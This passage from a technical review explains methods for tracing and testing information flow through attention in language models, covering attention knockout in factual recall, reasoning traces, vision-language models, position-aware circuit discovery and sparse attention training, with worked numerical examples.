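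Mueller and colleagues tested information flow routes on 11 combinations of task and model. Routes beat random circuits in eight of them, sometimes only narrowly, and were much worse than EAP-IG-inputs in all 11. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists an average of 0.59 for routes on Llama 3.1, but it takes the figures from Mueller and colleagues, so this isn't a second measurement.

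These results are strong evidence against using routes to find a small circuit for a whole task, but weaker evidence against using them to explain a single prediction. The benchmark's graph connects model components and leaves out token positions, so Mueller and colleagues had to adapt the method. The test also replaces activations the same way the best-scoring methods do when they search for circuits. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this helps those methods.

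Routes did better on a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. Routes scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG-inputs, while patching each connection separately scored 0.28.

### Adding a check to a fast search

In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) combine a similar backward search with an intervention. They score each attention link by the attention weight times the length of the value vector, keep the 15 strongest links into the last position, and repeat this up to four steps back. They ignore the start token and the feed-forward blocks. Then they switch off the kept links and compare the damage with that from switching off ten random sets of the same size.

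On the name task in GPT-2 small, the search kept an average of 195 links. Switching them off lowered the logit difference by 5.30, compared with 0.13 for random links, and did more damage than switching off random links in all 100 prompts. In GPT-2 medium, on a task of continuing repeated text, the same was true for 81 of 100 prompts. The search takes one run of the model, or about a dozen runs including the check, while patching every head once takes 145.

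Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that the comparison with random links is too easy. The kept links have large attention weights and most random links have tiny ones, so switching off the kept links removes far more attention. A fairer control would use random links with the same total weight. The search does find links that matter, but it missed some heads of the known circuits.

### Models that reason before answering

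Routes cover one run of the model, which is a limitation for models that write out their reasoning first. The choice of each word of the reasoning affects the answer, but this effect passes through the text and not through the links within a single run. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, criticise routes for measuring only direct contributions from the input to the answer. Their own method, VTRACE, is for models that process images and text. It puts the direct contributions between all pairs of tokens in a matrix $\widehat W$ and adds up every path through it:

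$$R=\gamma\widehat W+\gamma^2\widehat W^2+\gamma^3\widehat W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much longer paths count. The sum is finite because tokens can only influence later ones.

Adding up all the paths matters when many weak ones carry the same evidence. Suppose part of an image has a direct link of 0.02 to the answer. It also has a link of 0.1 to each of ten words in the reasoning, and each of those words has a link of 0.1 to the answer. With $\gamma=1$, the indirect paths add 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, for a total of 0.12. A threshold of 0.15 on each link would have removed all of these links.

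In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the answer depended on an officer's cap in a photograph. Ranking the 176 parts of the image by direct contribution put the cap 164th. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

They also compared methods by deleting tokens in order of importance and measuring how likely the model's original response remained. Lower scores are better. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, their own method, VTRACE, scored 0.180, routes 0.222 and rollout 0.273. This suggests that routes identify the tokens that matter better than rollout does.

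*DeltaTrace* (2026) handles cancellation by giving tokens signed scores, which keep evidence for a response separate from evidence against it. In the example with (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), a signed measure of the first coordinate would give the three vectors scores of 3, −2 and 0, whereas the proximity formula scores the first two as zero. The method also accounts for simultaneous changes in the inputs to attention instead of holding the attention pattern fixed. On Qwen3.5-9B, it did better than FlashTrace, another method for tracing evidence through written reasoning, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. Those results don't separate the benefit of signed scores from that of the other changes.

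## Cutting attention links to test a route

Information flow routes show what moved through the model in an ordinary run. To find out whether a prediction depended on a link, researchers cut the link and measure what changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method, *attention knockout*.

To stop position $i$ from attending to position $c$ in some layer, they set the score $s_{ic}$ to minus infinity in every head of that layer, before the softmax. The causal mask does the same to later positions. The weight on $c$ becomes exactly zero, and the other weights grow in proportion so that they still sum to 1:

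$$a'_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ic}}\qquad (j\ne c)$$

If $v_c=f(x_c)$ is the transformed vector at the source and $o_i$ is the head's output, the cut changes the output by

$$o'_i-o_i=\frac{a_{ic}}{1-a_{ic}}\,(o_i-v_c)$$

A cut therefore leaves a head's output unchanged if that output already equals $v_c$. If the weight on $c$ is 0.9, the fraction is 9, so the cut can change the output a lot even when $v_c$ is very short.

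Two other interventions look similar. An experimenter can zero the contribution $a_{ic}v_c$ after the softmax, which leaves the other weights as they were. Or they can patch in the whole attention pattern from another prompt and keep the values from this one. In "Mary Paris who", the small head from the first section gives these results at position 3:

| Intervention | Weights on the three positions | First number of the output |
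|---|---|---|
| None | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 | 0.851 |
| Knockout of the link from "Mary" | 0, 0.119, 0.881 | −0.119 |
| Zeroing the contribution of "Mary" | 0, 0.016, 0.117 | −0.016 |
| Pattern from "Mary Paris where" | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | −0.851 |

Knockout tests what the head does when it can't attend to "Mary" and divides its attention among the other tokens instead. Zeroing tests how much of the output came from "Mary" with everything else unchanged, but it leaves weights that sum to 0.133, which no softmax could produce. Patching the pattern tests whether the answer depends on how the head's attention differs between the two prompts, without removing anything.

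Geva and colleagues consider Value Zeroing, the method described alongside rollout, effectively the same as knockout. Both block the same content, but Value Zeroing doesn't rescale the other weights, so they can give different outputs.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues used knockout to study how language models complete facts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They tested a version of GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 such prompts that each model completed correctly.

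They stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music"), to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, or to itself. Each cut covered a window of neighbouring layers (9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J), which they moved through the model.

Cutting the links from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting the links from the other positions lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. The subject information arrived in the same range of layers whether or not the subject came first in the sentence.

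Most of the subject's information came from its last token. The researchers left one of the subject's tokens unblocked at a time, and GPT-2 usually still made the same prediction when that token was the last one. When they blocked the last token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

They also converted what each attention block added to the last position into a ranking of tokens, and counted an *extraction* if the top token was the model's final answer. The table shows the share of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer of GPT-2.

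| Positions that the last position could not attend to | Prompts with an extraction |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| All except itself and the subject's last token | 44.4% |
| All non-subject positions | 31.5% |
| All subject positions | 30.2% |
| All except the first position | 0% |

The attention blocks did more than copy an answer already prominent at the subject, because in the extraction cases the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector promoted.

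To find out how facts get into the subject's vector, Geva and colleagues disabled whole attention or feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time. They then took the 50 tokens that the vector promoted most and measured what share also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Disabling the early feed-forward blocks lowered this share by about 88%, while disabling the attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%.

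They conclude that early feed-forward blocks add many facts to the subject's last token, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the relevant fact. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contribute more than the feed-forward blocks to factual recall at the subject's last token.

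### Images and text

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and puts them in the same sequence as the text, so researchers can cut the image tokens' attention links in the same way. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two routes from the image to the answer. The last position can attend to the image directly, or the text tokens can attend to the image and pass the information on to the last position. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The three columns for cuts give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

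| Test | Cut image to text | Cut image to last position | Cut text to last position | Accuracy without the image | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects (Controlled Images) | −40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0% | 99.5% |
| Relations between objects (Controlled CLEVR) | −41.2 | −9.6 | −6.9 | 25.0% | 94.6% |
| Relations between objects (COCO_two) | −27.5 | +1.6 | +0.7 | 36.6% | 76.8% |
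| Location of an object (VG_QA_one) | −20.9 | +6.8 | −3.5 | 17.7% | 55.7% |
| Recognising an object (Shapes) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.5% | 100% |

For relations between objects, the route through the text matters much more than the direct route. However, cutting the links from the text to the last position did little harm, which is surprising if the information has to pass through those links. It may have reached the last position another way, for instance through the formatting tokens that chat prompts usually have between the question and the answer.

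Other studies use knockout to find where in the model this happens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocks attention to an object's tokens in groups of four layers. In LLaVA models, performance dropped significantly when the cuts were in early to middle layers and hardly at all when they were in later ones. *From Vision to Language* (2026) extends the method to video by blocking attention to the video from each part of the prompt separately.

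### Long reasoning traces

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut whole sentences out of a model's written reasoning. They gave ten hard mathematics problems to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

Researchers tested each sentence by stopping all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They kept the text unchanged and measured how far the model's predicted probabilities for each later token moved from their normal values. Averaging these changes over the tokens of a later sentence estimates how much that sentence depends on the blocked one.

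They checked the results against a method that doesn't alter attention. It generates 100 continuations from the point where a sentence begins and compares those that contain the sentence with those that have something else in its place. A later sentence that appears less often without the earlier one probably depends on it.

The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Unlike knockout on a fixed text, resampling includes a sentence's effect on which words the model generates next. Still, a correlation of 0.20 is too low to use either measure as a substitute for the other.

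Knockout measures some indirect effects of one sentence on another as well as the direct effect, although Bogdan and colleagues describe it as isolating the direct effect. If sentence 5 uses a result from sentence 2, and sentence 9 gets that result from sentence 5, cutting sentence 2 off from all later tokens also removes this indirect path from sentence 2 to sentence 9.

### Weakening links instead of cutting them

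An earlier method turns attention down without cutting it completely. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, multiply every score that a chosen token receives by $1-f$, in all heads and layers:

$$\tilde s_{ic}=(1-f)\,s_{ic},\qquad f=0.9$$

They then measure how much the model's loss on the target text rises. Repeating this for each token gives every token an importance score and takes one run per token. For "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the target, "burgers" got the highest score.

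Multiplying a score by 0.1 moves it towards zero, which reduces attention only if the score was positive. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with scores of 3 and 1. Suppressing the first changes its score to 0.3 and its weight from 0.88 to 0.33. If the scores are instead −3 and −1, suppressing the first changes its score to −0.3 and raises its weight from 0.12 to 0.67.

Adding $\log(1-f)$ to the score would avoid this, because it multiplies $e^{s}$ by $1-f$ whatever the sign of $s$. Deiseroth and colleagues tried an additive version on images. It did slightly better than the multiplicative version when they suppressed one token at a time and slightly worse when they suppressed groups of similar tokens, so they kept the multiplicative version.

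The AtMan paper reports a test on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages in which people have marked the answers. Precision is the share of the importance a method assigns that falls on the marked answer. With GPT-J, AtMan scored 73.7, compared with 72.7 for Chefer, Gur and Wolf's relevance method and 23.1 for attention rollout.

The comparison with rollout is hardly fair. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models without a causal mask, and it does not account for the output, so Deiseroth and colleagues had to adapt it by appending the answer to the prompt. On images, they saw large artefacts at the last two patches, which they suspect the causal mask caused. Explanations also score higher on the test when they agree with human annotators, so the test measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

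### Circuits that keep positions apart

Most automatic searches for circuits give each connection between components one score for the whole text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this scoring merges routes that should stay separate.

If a search sums each connection's effects across positions, an effect of +100 at one position and −100 at another add up to zero, and the search drops a connection that matters a lot at both. Summing can also rank a connection too high. A connection with an effect of 5 at each of 30 positions totals 150 and outranks one with an effect of 100 at a single position. A circuit that doesn't distinguish between positions also has to include each connection at every position, even if it matters at only one.

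Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the name task in GPT-2 small. When they let effects at different positions cancel out, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed. When they ranked connections by their largest effect at one position instead of their total effect, 17.5% changed. By comparison, rankings from different samples of prompts differed by less than 4%.

Their own method scores each connection separately at each position, including the links that attention makes between positions. A source can affect a head at position $t$ through its value or its key, and the query at $t$ determines how well that key matches. The method replaces one of these three vectors with its counterpart from a contrast prompt and recomputes the head's output. If $z$ is the normal output, $z^*$ the new one and $M$ the measure of the model's answer, the link's score is

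$$(z^*-z)\cdot\nabla_z M$$

The method approximates only the effect on later layers, as does Kramár and colleagues' correction to attribution patching. When the method replaces a query, it does so only in the score for the link in question.

In the small head, let $M$ be the first number of the output, so its gradient is 1. The link from position 1 to position 3 in "Mary Paris who" then gets these scores:

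| Vector replaced | Contrast prompt "Paris Paris who" | Contrast prompt "Mary Paris where" |
|---|---|---|
| Value at position 1 | −1.73 | 0 |
| Key at position 1 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Query at position 3 | 0 | −0.85 |

The scores separate the effect of the content at position 1 from the effect of its attention weight. They depend on the contrast prompt, as patching results generally do.

When prompts differ in length, position 5 may be the subject in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every prompt into the same ordered list of spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and add up the scores within each span. A language model can write and apply these lists. When the model was also given the tokens with the largest gradients, its lists produced circuits about as faithful as those from human-written lists. Positive and negative scores within a span can still partly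 cancel when added.

On the greater-than task, circuits with positions matched the full model about as well as circuits without positions did, but used orders of magnitude fewer connections. They had the same advantage on the name task and on a test of gender bias in Llama 3 8B.

### Two routes that are each enough

If the same information reaches the answer by two routes, cutting either one may change almost nothing. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.45 to each of two tokens with value 1, and a weight of 0.1 to its own position, which has value 0. The output is 0.9. Let the probability of the right answer be $\sigma(10(o-0.5))$, where $o$ is the output and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

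| Intervention | Output | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Knockout of the first link | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Knockout of the second link | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Knockout of both links | 0 | 0.01 |
| Zeroing the first contribution only | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Knocking out the links one at a time would suggest that neither matters much. This is partly due to attention self-repair, because when the first link is cut, the softmax shifts most of its weight to the second. Zeroing the first link's contribution after the softmax prevents this shift, and the probability falls to 0.38.

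One way to test a route is to cut all the others. If the answer stays the same, that route is sufficient, even if the model doesn't need it. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, did this with a small model that reasons in six internal vectors instead of words. Its task was a chain of multiplications and additions with 50 possible answers. Stopping the answer position from attending to any of the six vectors or the markers around them reduced accuracy to 3.8%, but leaving any one of the first four vectors open restored most of the accuracy.

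The shape recognition test in Qwen3-VL-4B looks like another case of redundant routes. Accuracy fell from 100% to 24.5% without the image, so the model needed it. But cutting only the link between the image and the last position changed nothing, and neither did cutting only the link between the image and the text. Each route was probably enough by itself, though the published comparison doesn't include cutting both.

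Testing all combinations of cuts soon becomes impractical, since 10 links have 1,023 possible sets to cut. Deiseroth and colleagues reduce the problem for images by suppressing each patch together with similar patches, because an object usually covers several patches. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a circuit search that accounts for interactions between components.

### Compensation by later layers

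Later layers can also make up for a cut. Suppose a link normally adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head adds 1.5 more than usual when the link is missing. Cutting the link then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. GPT-2 small has heads that compensate like this on the name task.

To measure the link's effect without compensation from later heads, an experimenter can repeat the cut while holding those heads' outputs at their recorded values. The logit difference then falls by the full 2. This drop measures what the link contributed in the normal run, while the smaller drop from the original cut measures how much worse the model does without the link.

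### Detours

Information can also take a different path around a cut. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found no significant change when they blocked attention to the relation's positions in only one layer at a time. They suggest that the model processes this information over several layers. Information may also have reached the last position before the layer they cut, so they used windows of layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies knockout to models that turn images and instructions into actions, uses windows for a similar reason.

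Cutting the direct link between two positions in every layer leaves the paths through other positions intact. For positions 10 apart in a 12-layer model, the cut removes only 12 of the 352,716 permitted paths. To block the rest, the experimenter has to stop every later position from attending to the source, as Bogdan and colleagues did with sentences.

During text generation, the timing of the cut also matters. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) blocks attention to the image from a chosen point in the answer onwards but keeps the keys and values computed before then, so later tokens can still use what earlier tokens took from the image. If the answer doesn't change, the model didn't need to attend to the image after that point, but it may have relied on the image earlier.

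### States the model never reaches by itself

The errors described so far make a link look less important than it is. Cutting a link can also make it look too important, because the cut can put the model in a state unlike anything in its training.

Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first token usually lowered the probability of the answer substantially, whatever the token was. When they left attention to that token intact, cutting the subject's links lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of cutting the other positions' links shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

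Geva and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the first position. The first token is probably an attention sink in these models, in which case blocking attention to it makes a head's other contributions much larger than usual. The damage is then weak evidence about the information in the first token. The two peaks, for the relation and then the subject, remained when they didn't block attention to this token, so their main finding doesn't depend on blocking it.

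Weaker interventions may help keep the model in a normal state. Deiseroth and colleagues got worse explanations when they masked tokens completely than when they reduced the attention scores. But they judged the explanations by agreement with human annotations, which is only indirect evidence that the model stayed in a normal state when the scores were reduced.

### Training models to use few links

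The experiments so far cut links in a finished model. Researchers can also train a model to do without most of its links, which gives an idea of how many it needs. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues adapted an earlier method called SPARTAN, which three of them had developed for models that predict how objects in a scene will move and interact. They gave every attention link a gate that is either open or closed:

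$$g_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\qquad P(g_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j),\qquad o_i=\sum_j g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the usual query and key, so the gates depend on the input. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and decreases when it is above.

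| Model | Length of training texts | Original loss | Loss limit | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. The increases in loss correspond to about 2% and 4% higher perplexity. In a 64-token text, a causal mask permits 2,080 links per head. Keeping 0.22% of them leaves about 5, so most positions in most heads receive nothing.

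OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with longer texts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with about 0.4% of its attention links remaining found a hidden passage in 91.9% of cases, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary version.

The circuits also became smaller. Depending on the task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. In one copying example, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the training and 9 after.

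The gate acts after the softmax, so closing it is like zeroing a contribution and doesn't increase the remaining weights. A head can close all its gates and add nothing, which makes an attention sink unnecessary. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the start token was close to zero from layer 5 onwards.

But the softmax still includes tokens behind closed gates, so these tokens can take weight away from the others, like the competitor with a value of 0 in the earlier example. The figures of 0.22% and 0.44% therefore count only the links that move content and leave out the effect a token has through the attention pattern.

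*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main drawback. Fine-tuning also changes the wiring, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants to explain the original model. Draye and colleagues compared the open links in each head of the sparse GPT-2 with the same number of the strongest links in the corresponding original head. Only about 5% to 10% matched, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. A model can thus predict text almost as well with less than 1% of its attention links, but most of the links it keeps are not the ones the original model used most.
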